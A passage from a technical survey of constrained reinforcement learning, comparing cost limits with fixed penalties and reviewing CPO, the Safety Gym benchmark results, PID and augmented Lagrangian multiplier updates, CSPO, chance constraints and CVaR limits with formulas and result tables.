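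Supporters of this view also make an argument about accountability that does not depend on any of this mathematics. A limit is a public statement about the finished system, so other people can check whether it is true and object to it. Raising the limit visibly relaxes the requirement, while lowering a penalty relaxes it just as much but looks like routine tuning. They give the example of a language model that must never produce unsafe responses. If it is trained with a fixed penalty, it may end up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers, even though nobody has stated that this is acceptable. A limit above zero on the average number of unsafe responses allows the same exchange but states how much of it is acceptable.

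Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements. They accept that a penalty may be the better choice for a preference, such as a slightly smoother ride.

Ray and colleagues similarly argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. For instance, a delivery robot may need to be quiet enough not to wake anyone, but making it quieter than that helps nobody. With a fixed penalty, training would keep making the robot quieter at the expense of speed, whereas with a limit, the multiplier falls once the robot is quiet enough, and training then mainly improves its speed.

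This argument fits collisions with people badly, because fewer collisions are always better, down to zero. A limit of two collisions per million trips is a level somebody has decided to accept, and safety would still improve below it.

### Applications in which the average matters

Operators of communication networks often care about average performance. *Constrained Thompson Sampling for Wireless Link Optimization* (2019) describes delay as a soft requirement. Wireless channel conditions keep changing, so occasional long delays are often unavoidable, and they are acceptable as long as the average delay across many data flows stays below a threshold. Holding every packet to that threshold could make the network slower or more expensive without helping its users much.

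*Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) gives the example of a battery-powered wireless transmitter that must balance its average power use against the average length of its queue. A limit on average power use is close to a physical requirement here, because the transmitter sends a very large number of packets on one battery and its average power use largely determines how long the battery lasts. An electric car is different because it has to reach the next charging station on every trip.

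A limit on every step would make no sense for a requirement about shares of time, like the one Calvo-Fullana and colleagues gave their robot, because no single step can satisfy or break such a requirement.

Electricity networks need both cumulative limits and limits at every step. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) describes total revenue and network throughput as suited to cumulative limits, which can also cover cases where operators permit a temporary excess. Some researchers have even replaced moment-by-moment voltage limits with cumulative ones. According to the review, this may not capture every safety requirement but is much better than having no constraint. *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses cumulative limits for soft requirements and limits at every step for hard ones.

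For physical danger, the best argument for limiting the average cost is that the average measures harm. Ray and colleagues say that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened, and that equal total costs typically carry equal amounts of risk. This is reasonable for a city with a large fleet of driverless cars. If every second too close to another road user is equally dangerous, a policy that spends four seconds too close on each of 25 crossings in 1,000 will injure as many people as one that spends one second too close on each of 100, so the city has no reason to prefer either.

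The argument fails if four consecutive seconds are more than four times as dangerous as one. The designer can then give longer or more serious events a higher cost, but must again choose weights by hand.

Other researchers reject a limit on average cost for driving. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, agree that tuning penalties is slow, but object that such a limit allows small enough violations on every trip, whereas a single collision is unacceptable. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) adds that a policy can meet the limit by behaving perfectly in easy scenarios and failing often in a hard one. In late 2026, Mestres and colleagues still described a limit on expected cumulative cost as a common approach.

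### Constrained Policy Optimization

Ray and colleagues also object to fixed penalties because a penalty that eventually leads to a safe policy doesn't keep earlier policies safe. A learned multiplier has the same problem because it rises only after a violation. Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy close to the limit during training.

CPO has no multiplier that carries over from one round to the next. In each round it uses recorded episodes from the current policy, π_k, to solve a small optimisation problem:

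maximise E[A_r] over new policies π,
subject to J_c(π_k) + E[A_c] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
and D(π, π_k) ≤ ρ

A_r and A_c are the reward and cost advantages that PPO-Lagrangian also uses. The averages E are over the states that the old policy visited and the actions that the new one would take there. The middle line requires the new policy's predicted cost to be within the limit. This prediction becomes unreliable for policies that behave very differently from the one that produced the data, so the last line keeps the new policy inside a *trust region*, where its action probabilities may differ from the old ones only by a small amount ρ.

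To solve the problem for a large neural network, CPO approximates reward and cost as linear functions of the policy's parameters near the current policy. It calculates a new Lagrange multiplier for this simplified problem at each update. If the current policy is so far over the limit that no step within the trust region can bring it back, CPO takes a step chosen only to reduce cost. It also tests each proposed step against the recorded data and shortens the step if the predicted cost is too high.

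Because the prediction can be wrong, the guarantee is approximate. Without the straight-line simplification, the cost of the new policy satisfies

J_c(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2ρ) γ A_max / (1 − γ)²

A_max is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the new policy's expected cost advantage. With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1,400 times A_max. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost of any policy cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if A_max is below about 0.07. The bound describes the worst case, and actual excesses can be much smaller.

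Achiam and colleagues compared CPO with a primal-dual method that used the same trust region. Their simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO approximately met the limit in every task and followed it almost exactly in the simplest ones. The primal-dual method usually met the limit by the end but often overshot or overcorrected during training. The four-legged robot, for example, stayed roughly within its limit until it learned to run, at around the 350th round. Its cost then jumped because the new skill required a much higher multiplier. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but could greatly reduce the reward.

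### The Safety Gym experiment

Two years later, Ray and colleagues tested CPO again on Safety Gym and reached the opposite conclusion. Safety Gym has three simulated robots: Point, which moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which walks on four legs. Each robot has three tasks: reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a series of goals. Each task has two levels of difficulty with obstacles, which makes 18 environments. The layout changes at random before every episode. The obstacles include dangerous areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects called gremlins.

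Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. The robot received a cost of 1 for each step with any unsafe interaction, and the limit d was 25 for every robot and task. A robot could therefore act unsafely in 2.5% of its steps and still comply. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. Ray and colleagues repeated each training run three times with different random seeds, which determine the chance events in a run.

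Each of the three measures is a fraction of the result for plain PPO. Return is the final policy's reward. Violation is the amount by which the final policy's average cost exceeds 25, or zero if it doesn't. Cost rate is the average cost over all of training. TRPO-Lagrangian combines a learned multiplier with TRPO, the older trust-region algorithm that CPO builds on.

| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Violation, all 18 | Cost rate, all 18 | Return, Doggo | Violation, Doggo |
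|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

On a task where the cost limit is 25 and plain PPO has an average cost of 75, a violation of 0.593 corresponds to an average cost of about 55, more than twice the limit, and a violation of 0.026 to about 26. The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit, but CPO did not. Ray and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new tasks were harder than those of 2017. Ray and colleagues also left out a component of the original CPO experiments that predicted unsafe states and added a safety margin, although Achiam and colleagues had found that CPO nearly met its limits without it. Achiam (2021) later wrote in *Exploration and Safety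 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that Safety Gym had exposed the limitations of CPO and prompted work on better multiplier updates instead.

The averages don't show how violations were spread across the 54 training runs per algorithm. An average violation of 0.026 could in principle come from a small excess in many runs or from one run that was worse than plain PPO. Ray and colleagues, who also had the learning curves for each task, say only that the Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably" enforce the limit. They also warn that they tuned the algorithms by hand and that none of the results shows the best an algorithm can do.

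A return of 0.24 is also hard to judge, because nobody knows the highest return a compliant policy could earn in these tasks. Any compliant policy would lose some return relative to plain PPO, which earns part of its reward by taking risks. PPO-Lagrangian's return was 0.354 on the easier level and 0.126 on the level with more obstacles.

The Doggo results show that the trade-off between return and safety can't be the whole explanation. Plain PPO taught Doggo to walk and earn a high return. With a learned multiplier, Doggo's return was zero and its violation was close to zero, probably because a robot that makes no progress seldom runs into anything. Such a policy complies with the limit but is useless. CPO earned about half of plain PPO's return with Doggo, but its violation was slightly larger than with an algorithm that ignores costs. Excluding Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's average return would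 be 0.36.

Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below any policy that meets it, so a Doggo policy that achieves nothing ranks above one that walks but breaks the limit. This follows from treating the limit as a requirement, and it makes sense when a violation could injure someone. It is harder to defend when the limit is a round number applied to every task. On the Point tasks, CPO matched plain PPO's return with about two thirds less violation, and some designers would prefer that to PPO-Lagrangian's return of 0.348.

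The experiment was an early comparison of ways to enforce a limit, and researchers have since proposed and tested better rules for updating the multiplier. It offers little direct support for this view's larger claims. Ray and colleagues did not test a fixed penalty on Safety Gym, so the results don't show that limits work better than penalties. Every constrained algorithm also used the same limit on average cost, so the results can't show that limiting the average is better than limiting the worst cases.

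### Mistakes in the cost function

All of these methods assume that the cost function measures the right thing. Ray and colleagues respond to the criticism that constraints only move the specification problem by arguing that developers can learn cost functions from people and reuse them. They expect this learning to be easier when instructions are divided into "do"s and "don't"s, because an algorithm that uses the division has fewer possibilities to search and typically needs fewer examples.

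They call this a conjecture, and their experiments did not test it, since Safety Gym comes with its cost functions already defined. They suggest two tests for future work. One moves a trained system to an environment with the same task but different safety requirements. The other keeps the safety requirements and changes the task, to see whether the system forgets how to be safe while it learns the new task.

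Even a rule against hitting people may not transfer easily. In a factory, any contact between a robot and a worker may signal danger. A cost function learned there could penalise a care robot for helping a patient out of bed.

Chen and colleagues also point out that designing a cost function that leads to safe behaviour generally takes lengthy tuning, which constraints were meant to remove. Safety Gym avoids most of this tuning by using an all-or-nothing cost, but it then assigns the same cost to knocking a vase as to hitting a moving gremlin.

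Keeping the cost separate does make mistakes easier to fix. Suppose an engineer finds that a car's cost function leaves out cyclists. With a limit, the engineer can add them and retrain, and the multiplier will adjust to the new cost. The engineer would have to retune a fixed penalty, because adding cyclists changes the balance between speed and safety.

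## The view that the fault lies in how the multiplier is updated

Some researchers accept a limit on the average cost and blame most violations on the rule that adjusts the Lagrange multiplier. Achiam, who had worked on both CPO and Safety Gym, went on to co-write a widely tested proposal for a better rule. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, want more than a final policy within the limit. Ideally, every policy that training produces should be within it:

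maximise J_r(π_k), subject to J_c(π_m) ≤ d for every round m from 0 to k

The standard method does badly by this measure because λ changes slowly, and training may produce many violating policies before the penalty takes full effect. Achiam made a stronger objection in 2021, that oscillation makes the standard method unsuitable if the limit marks a margin of safety from a catastrophe that must never happen. A steadier multiplier would help keep the policy inside that margin, but it could not rule out the catastrophe, because J_c is still an average.

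### The standard update as integral control

A controller measures some quantity, compares it with a target and adjusts an input to close the gap. In a car's cruise control, the quantity is speed and the input is the throttle. In constrained reinforcement learning, the quantity is J_c, the target is the limit d and the input is λ. Under the standard update, λ is the sum of past excesses over the limit, multiplied by a step size (η in the taxi example, K_I from here on). Engineers call this *integral control*, because the input depends on the accumulated past error rather than the present error. A cruise control of this kind would keep opening the throttle while the car was too slow, so the throttle would be widest just as the car got back to the right speed, and the car would then go too fast.

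The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks only when the cost has fallen back to the limit, a quarter of a cycle after the cost peaked. Stooke and colleagues observed this lag while training Doggo, the four-legged Safety Gym robot, to press buttons. They also saw oscillation or overshoot that was slow to settle in most of the Safety Gym environments.

Their analysis builds on work from 1988 by John Platt and Alan Barr. Suppose the policy has a single adjustable parameter x, with reward R(x) and cost C(x), and that x and λ change in very small steps. Writing one prime for a rate of change and two for its own rate of change, the two updates combine into

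x″ = −A x′ − K_I (C(x) − d) C′(x), with A = −R″(x) + λC″(x)

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the cost back towards the limit, and A acts as friction. If each further increase in x earns less reward than the last, A is positive and the swings die out. If reward and cost both change linearly, as they do with the taxi's share of hasty trips, A is zero and the swings never stop. Raising K_I strengthens the pull towards the limit but doesn't increase A.

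### The PID Lagrangian

Stooke and colleagues replaced integral control with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, one of the most common techniques in engineering. Each round, the algorithm calculates

I = max(0, previous I + J_c − d)
D = max(0, J_c − previous J_c)
λ = max(0, K_P (J_c − d) + K_I I + K_D D)

The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives back the standard method.

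The *proportional* term responds to the current excess, so it raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and lowers it as soon as the cost falls below. In the spring equation, it adds a nonnegative amount, K_P C′(x)², to the friction. The *derivative* term responds to a rising cost even while the policy is within the limit, so λ can increase before a violation. This term is zero when the cost is falling. The *integral* term is necessary because the other two are zero when the cost is steady at the limit, where λ usually has to stay positive.

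The table follows an invented sequence of costs with a limit of 25 and all three gains at 0.1.

| Round | J_c | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 35 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 45 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 35 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The integral term alone would still be at its highest in round 5, when the violation is over. With all three terms, λ peaks in round 3, when the cost does. In real training the costs would respond to λ, so the violation would also be smaller.

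Measured costs are noisy, and the new terms would pass that noise to λ. Stooke and colleagues therefore smoothed both terms and calculated the derivative over 15 rounds instead of one. They also trained separate critics for reward and cost, since a single critic for the penalised reward might not adapt fast enough when λ changes quickly.

Their main experiments used four Safety Gym tasks with limits between 25 and 200. They scored each run by its hard cumulative violation, the sum of every excess over the limit during training. On all four tasks, adding a proportional term reduced this sum for a wide range of K_I. The advantage disappeared once K_I reached about 0.1, where the integral term dominated. A large K_I alone also suppressed the oscillations, but λ then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. With the proportional term, λ stayed fairly steady, and the robot could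 improve its reward in every round.

Derivative control removed the remaining overshoot in one of the Doggo tasks. In two other tests, Stooke and colleagues raised the limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 in one and from 50 to 100 in the other. With a derivative term, the cost climbed towards the new limit more gradually, which would give a human supervisor more time to step in.

These results concern how cost approaches its limit during training, and some of the limits were loose. With a limit of 200, the Doggo robot could act unsafely in a fifth of its 1,000 steps and still comply.

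*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) points out that PID's integral term grows very quickly when the limit is tight and the first policies are unsafe. The paper replaces this running sum with a weighted average of past excesses, which cannot build up in the same way. But the average fades to zero once the excess does, so if the task needs a positive λ, training can settle only at a cost somewhat above the limit, where the excess is large enough to sustain that λ.

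### A quadratic penalty

An older remedy, the *augmented Lagrangian*, changes the objective instead of the update. It subtracts a second penalty that grows with the square of the excess:

J_r − λ(J_c − d) − (ρ/2)(J_c − d)²

The designer chooses ρ. When the algorithm improves the policy, the effective price of a unit of cost is

max(0, λ + ρ(J_c − d))

With λ = 2, ρ = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the effective multiplier is 2 at the limit, 3 at a cost of 35 and 1 at a cost of 15. It reaches zero at a cost of 5, so the penalty takes effect well before a violation. The quadratic term also breaks ties like the one in the taxi example, because a policy whose cost differs from the limit scores slightly less than one that meets it exactly.

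The second part of this effective multiplier is a proportional term. Achiam showed that a quadratic penalty combined with the standard update amounts to PID control without the derivative, with ρ as K_P. In the classical version, though, ρ is also the step size for λ, and the algorithm increases ρ whenever violations do not shrink. Belouadah and colleagues warn that this coupling can make λ grow rapidly and oscillate in deep reinforcement learning, where cost estimates are noisy. Separate gains avoid the coupling but give the designer one more number to tune.

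### Step sizes that depend on the multiplier

The policy update also has a step size, and its best value depends on λ. A larger λ makes the penalized objective steeper and more sharply curved, so a step that was small enough before can overshoot. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated car with λ held fixed. Of two step sizes, 0.0006 worked better at λ = 1 and 0.0003 worked better at λ = 5.

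They derived two rules that shrink the policy's step as λ grows. In their experiments these were

0.001 / (λ + 3) and 0.015 / (λ + 6)²

As λ rises from 0 to 5, the first falls from about 0.00033 to 0.00013 and the second from about 0.00042 to 0.00012. The derivation assumes that the Lagrangian has a single, well-rounded optimum, which Chen and colleagues concede is generally false in reinforcement learning. Their guarantee that costs stay within the limit also applies only to the average over all the policies in training.

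The practical version also uses PID to update λ. On four tasks with a cost limit of 10, Chen and colleagues compared it with four constant step sizes. It did better than all of them on two tasks and about as well as the best on the other two. They then multiplied the settings by eight factors between 0.2 and 4 on one of the car tasks. The average return was 529 and 531 with the two adaptive rules and 514 with a constant step, mainly because learning was slow when the constant step was very small. The average cost was within the limit in five of the eight cases with a constant step, four with the first adaptive rule and five with the second. Adaptive steps therefore seem to make good returns easier to reach, with no clear effect on violations.

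### Comparison with the best fixed multiplier

None of these experiments shows how close an automatic update comes to the best result any λ could achieve. Spoor and colleagues set out to measure this gap with 2,480 training runs on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four of the eight tasks, the Point robot had to circle, reach goals, press buttons or push a box without entering unsafe areas. In the other four, walking and running robots had to move forward as fast as possible under a speed limit. Each run lasted 35 million steps, and each setting had ten runs with different random seeds.

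With fixed multipliers, both return and cost fell as λ rose, apart from small stretches on two tasks. On the circle task, tightening the limit reduced reward only slightly until the limit reached about 20, then sharply below that. On the button task, the trade-off was close to a straight line. For the one-legged hopper, the curve of reward against cost was steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to 300 and then steep again. In theory, the curve of best reward against limit never gets steeper as the limit rises, so the hopper's policies in the flatter stretch were probably not the best available, unless noise between runs distorted the curve.

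Spoor and colleagues then read off the best fixed λ for each limit and compared it with two automatic updates, the standard one (gradient ascent) and PID without the derivative term (PI). The table gives average returns at a limit of 25, with average costs in brackets.

| Task | Best fixed λ | Fixed λ | Gradient ascent | PI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
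| Goal | 2.31 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Button | 4.33 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| Push | 0.73 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 1,292 (6.3) | 1,683 (24.5) | 1,444 (26.6) |
| Walker | 1.19 | 2,669 (3.0) | 3,128 (22.6) | 3,132 (29.8) |
| Half-cheetah | 1.70 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | 2,965 (16.8) |
| Ant | 1.28 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8) | 3,332 (18.6) |

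They also tested a limit of 10 on the Point tasks and 400 on the speed tasks, for 16 comparisons in all. Gradient ascent met the limit on average in 12 of them, and PI and the fixed λ in nine each. Among the methods that met the limit, gradient ascent had the highest return in seven comparisons, PI in six and the fixed λ in two. No method met the limit in the remaining comparison, the goal task at a limit of 25.

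Automatic updates thus did at least as well as a λ chosen with hindsight, and needed one setting instead of a sweep of 25. The supposedly optimal fixed λ often missed the limit by a wide margin, partly because Spoor and colleagues had to estimate it from a smoothed curve. An automatic update can correct such an error during training. Results also varied widely between runs, so a method that met the limit on average could still produce policies that exceeded it.

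The comparison is less informative about PID because Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Stooke and colleagues used 0.25 and 1 for K_P. On the goal task with a cost limit of 10, PI finished with an average cost of 27.5. The best fixed λ was 4.67, but if the cost exceeded the limit by 17.5 every round, the integral term would add only about 3.1 to λ over the 1,750 rounds of training. The multiplier may have risen too slowly to reach a suitable value before training ended.

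### Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization

The same excess can call for a strong correction or a gentle one. If the cost hardly changes when the policy's parameters change, the policy has far to go to get back within the limit. If the cost changes sharply, a small step is enough and a large one overshoots. Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization (CSPO), the 2026 method of Belouadah and colleagues, takes this into account. It keeps the standard update for λ but, during a violation, adds a correction to the price:

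effective λ = λ + α (J_c − d) / (G² + ε)

G is the size of the cost's gradient, which measures how sharply the cost responds to the parameters, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The setting α, between 0 and 1, is roughly the fraction of the violation that each correction is meant to remove. With α = 0.3 and a violation of 10, the correction is 0.75 when G = 2 but only 0.12 when G = 5. The correction is zero when the cost is within the limit, so CSPO has the same solutions as the original problem.

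Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other algorithms on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs each. The table gives final returns for three of the algorithms, with costs in brackets. Each figure is the average of the middle half of the results.

| Task | CSPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, goals | 23.8 (23.7) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) |
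| Point, buttons | 10.2 (24.4) | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) |
| Car, goals | 27.1 (24.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) |
| Car, buttons | 0.7 (23.4) | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) |
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) |
| Humanoid | 6,497 (18.0) | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) |
| Half-cheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) |
| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) |
| Swimmer | 91.4 (4.8) | 64.3 (30.5) | 67.1 (24.7) |

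CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks, while PPO-Lagrangian met it on five. CSPO also recovered from violations faster on every task. On the Point goal task, CSPO took an average of 3.1 rounds to get back within the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian took 7.1. On the hopper task, CSPO took 2.3 rounds and PPO-Lagrangian took 20.7.

Much of this improvement may come from CSPO's quadratic penalty rather than the adjustment for G. APPO, a 2023 algorithm with an ordinary quadratic penalty, recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on eight of the nine tasks and faster than CSPO on three, though CSPO had higher returns on those three.

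Fast recovery also did not make violations rare. CSPO's policies exceeded the limit in more than 100 of the 500 training rounds on five of the nine tasks. On the Ant task, they exceeded it in about 123 rounds, compared with 122 for PPO-Lagrangian. The correction starts only after a violation has begun, and it relies on an accurate gradient of the cost. Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge that this gradient may be noisy when costs are sparse, as they would be for a car that almost never crashes.

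### Later tests of PID

PID did much worse than plain PPO-Lagrangian on the four navigation tasks in the CSPO experiments, earning less than a third of the return on three of them. It did far better on the half-cheetah and hopper tasks, and it recovered from violations faster than PPO-Lagrangian on seven of the nine tasks. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a different method, reports no significant difference between PID and TRPO-Lagrangian even after considerable tuning. On a task where the Car robot had to reach goals, PID had a lower average cost, 13.7 compared with 16.7. But the worst 1% of its episodes had costs above 83, compared with 64, and with 68 for an algorithm that ignored costs.

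Tuning probably explains part of the disagreement. On the Point goal task with a cost limit of 25, PID had a return of 24.7 and a cost of 30.8 in the experiments of Spoor and colleagues, but a return of 6.4 and a cost of 25.1 in the CSPO experiments. Both groups used the OmniSafe implementation, although their networks and training lengths also differed. In the original PID experiments, the gain over the standard update was largest when K_I was too small and disappeared when K_I was large. PID can clearly help when the multiplier is badly tuned, but the later comparisons don't show a consistent advantage over a well-tuned one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also mentions multiplier updates from 2026 based on active disturbance rejection control, which estimates unknown disturbances and cancels them.

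### What remains when the multiplier is steady

Even if one of these rules works perfectly and λ settles at a positive value, J_c equals d by complementary slackness, so the final policy still uses its whole cost allowance. In experiments by Spoor and colleagues with a cost limit of 25, gradient ascent finished with a cost between 22 and 28 on seven of the eight tasks.

Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. This would make violations rarer, but the reduction in return would depend on the task. When the researchers lowered the limit from 25 to 10, the return with gradient ascent fell from 22.8 to 6.6 on the goal task but hardly changed on the circle task.

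A better update also can't change which unsafe events make up the average. A policy with many brief unsafe events and one with a few long ones can both have a J_c equal to d, and each of these rules would respond to both the same way.

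## The view that the limit should cover the worst cases or every state

Some researchers think the limit should not apply to an average, however the multiplier is updated. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) object that such a limit allows any given state to be unsafe and gives no way to tell which states are unsafe.

The alternatives differ in strictness. A chance constraint limits how often an episode contains any unsafe event, and a CVaR limit also accounts for how bad the worst episodes are. The strictest limits apply to every episode or every state. Most of these methods keep a multiplier or a penalty but change what it applies to.

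### A limit on the probability of any unsafe event

A limit on average cost can enforce a limit on probability if the designer chooses the costs carefully. Suppose an episode has T + 1 steps and the probability of any unsafe event must be at most δ. Each step in an unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), each step in a safe state costs −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must be zero or less. For a 20-second crossing with one-second steps and δ = 0.05, each unsafe step costs 0.9975 and each safe step costs −0.0025.

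To see why this works, let U_t be 1 if step t is unsafe and 0 otherwise. The deductions of δ/(T + 1) add up to δ over the episode, so the requirement becomes

E[U_0 + U_1 + … + U_T] ≤ δ

The left side is the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never less than the probability of at least one unsafe step:

P(some step is unsafe) ≤ E[U_0 + U_1 + … + U_T] ≤ δ

Any algorithm for average costs, including PPO-Lagrangian, can therefore aim for a chance constraint. But the method can be too cautious, because an episode with four unsafe seconds counts four times. If every unsafe episode had four unsafe seconds, the algorithm would have to keep the probability of an unsafe episode below δ/4.

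An algorithm can also limit the probability of an unsafe episode directly. Chen and Paternain (2024), in *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning*, adjust λ according to whether the whole episode was safe. With δ = 0.05, an unsafe episode raises λ by 0.95 times the step size and a safe one lowers it by 0.05 times the step size, so λ holds steady on average when one episode in 20 is unsafe. But the estimated policy update is very noisy, because a single safe or unsafe result for a long episode doesn't show which action was at fault.

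Chen and Paternain compromise by adding λ to the reward at each step where the last N + 1 steps were all safe. With N = 0, the algorithm rewards each safe step separately, and with N = T, it rewards only a completely safe episode. They tested the method on six tasks with a simulated ball and a simulated car. A well-chosen N between 0 and T gave a better balance of return and safety than either extreme.

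Mestres and colleagues applied the first approach, with the adjusted costs, to real robots. Limiting the probability directly had tended to stall learning. They also made the cost rise gradually as the robot approached the edge of the safe region, so that training would favour staying well inside it. They trained a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, using δ = 0.1. While squatting, for example, it had to keep its body at least 40 centimetres above the ground. They used δ = 0.05 for a small drone, which had to fly between targets without coming within 10 centimetres of an obstacle.

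Their algorithm has no multiplier that carries over between rounds. It takes PPO's proposed step if the step meets a safety condition, and otherwise takes the closest step that does. The condition allows a policy within the limit to use only part of its remaining margin in one round, and requires a policy over the limit to reduce its cost.

In simulation, the humanoid learned to walk with far fewer unsafe episodes than under plain PPO and eventually earned a comparable reward. On the squatting task, the method was safer than PPO-Lagrangian with very similar performance, and it was both safer and better performing than CPO. A fixed penalty did about as well when its weight was right, but the right weight varied greatly between tasks. The policies worked on the physical robots without further training, and the drone dodged approaching obstacles.

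The guarantee derived above doesn't cover these results, because the experiments used a discount factor of 0.99, which gives little weight to late unsafe steps. Mestres and colleagues prove a weaker bound for this case, equal to δ times the average of 1/γ^k over all steps k. A ten-second humanoid episode has 500 steps, so the average is about 30 and the bound on the probability is about 3. For the drone, with 1,000 steps, the bound exceeds 100. Neither bound guarantees anything, because a probability can't exceed 1. A much smaller allowance per step would restore the guarantee but make the policy more cautious. Mestres and colleagues kept the discounting because it worked better in practice. They acknowledge that the experiments also broke other assumptions of their theory, such as the required number of episodes per round.

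### A limit on the worst episodes

A chance constraint treats a brief near miss and a series of collisions alike. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) developed Lagrangian methods for chance constraints and for CVaR, which also reflects how severe the worst episodes are.

Two hypothetical policies show the difference. A steady policy has a cost of 1 in every episode, while an erratic policy has a cost of 100 in 1% of episodes and no cost in the rest.

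| Measure | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of any cost | 100% | 1% |
| CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes | 1 | 20 |
| CVaR over the worst 1% of episodes | 1 | 100 |

The worst 5% of the erratic policy's episodes consist of the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing, so they cost 20 on average. The two policies are equivalent under a limit on average cost. The erratic one does better under a chance constraint on incurring any cost, and the steady one does better under a CVaR limit.

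To calculate CVaR, an algorithm doesn't have to sort all possible episodes. With α as the worst fraction, CVaR is also the solution of a small minimisation problem:

CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / α }

The expression reaches its minimum at ν = 0 for the erratic policy, where it equals 1/0.05 = 20, and at ν = 1 for the steady policy, where it equals 1. In general, the minimizing ν is the value at risk, the threshold at which the worst fraction α of episodes begins. Chow and colleagues use α for the confidence level, so their formula has 1 − α where this one has α.

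If κ is the limit on CVaR, the Lagrangian becomes

J_r − λ(ν + E[max(0, C − ν)] / α − κ)

The algorithm now improves the policy at the current λ and ν. It raises ν when more than a fraction α of episodes have a cost above ν, and lowers it when fewer do. It also raises λ when the estimated CVaR exceeds κ. An episode with a cost below ν incurs no penalty, while each unit of cost above ν incurs a penalty of λ/α, which is 20λ when the limit covers the worst 5% of episodes.

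The best action can therefore depend on what has already happened. A car can incur a little more cost if its total is far below ν, but not if it has already reached ν. Chow and colleagues add the running total of cost to the state so the policy can use it. They prove that their algorithms converge, but only to locally optimal policies, which no small change would improve. The proof assumes that at least one policy stays strictly below the limit. In a test on personalised advertising, the method kept revenue in the worst cases above a company's yearly target.

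### How many episodes the worst cases require

CVaR is harder to estimate than an average because most episodes contribute little information about it. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates that only about αN of N episodes affect the estimated gradient of a CVaR limit. With OmniSafe's sample settings, a round contains 20 Safety Gym episodes, so the worst 5% is a single episode.

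The same problem affects methods that maximise the average return of the worst episodes, because the usual algorithm discards all the other episodes in each batch. Two papers propose ways to use the discarded episodes. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but lowers any return above a threshold to that threshold, which gives the same solution if the threshold is right. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a second learning signal that lets the policy also learn from successful episodes. In the constrained problem, the reward part of the objective already uses every episode, so the shortage affects only what the policy learns about safety.

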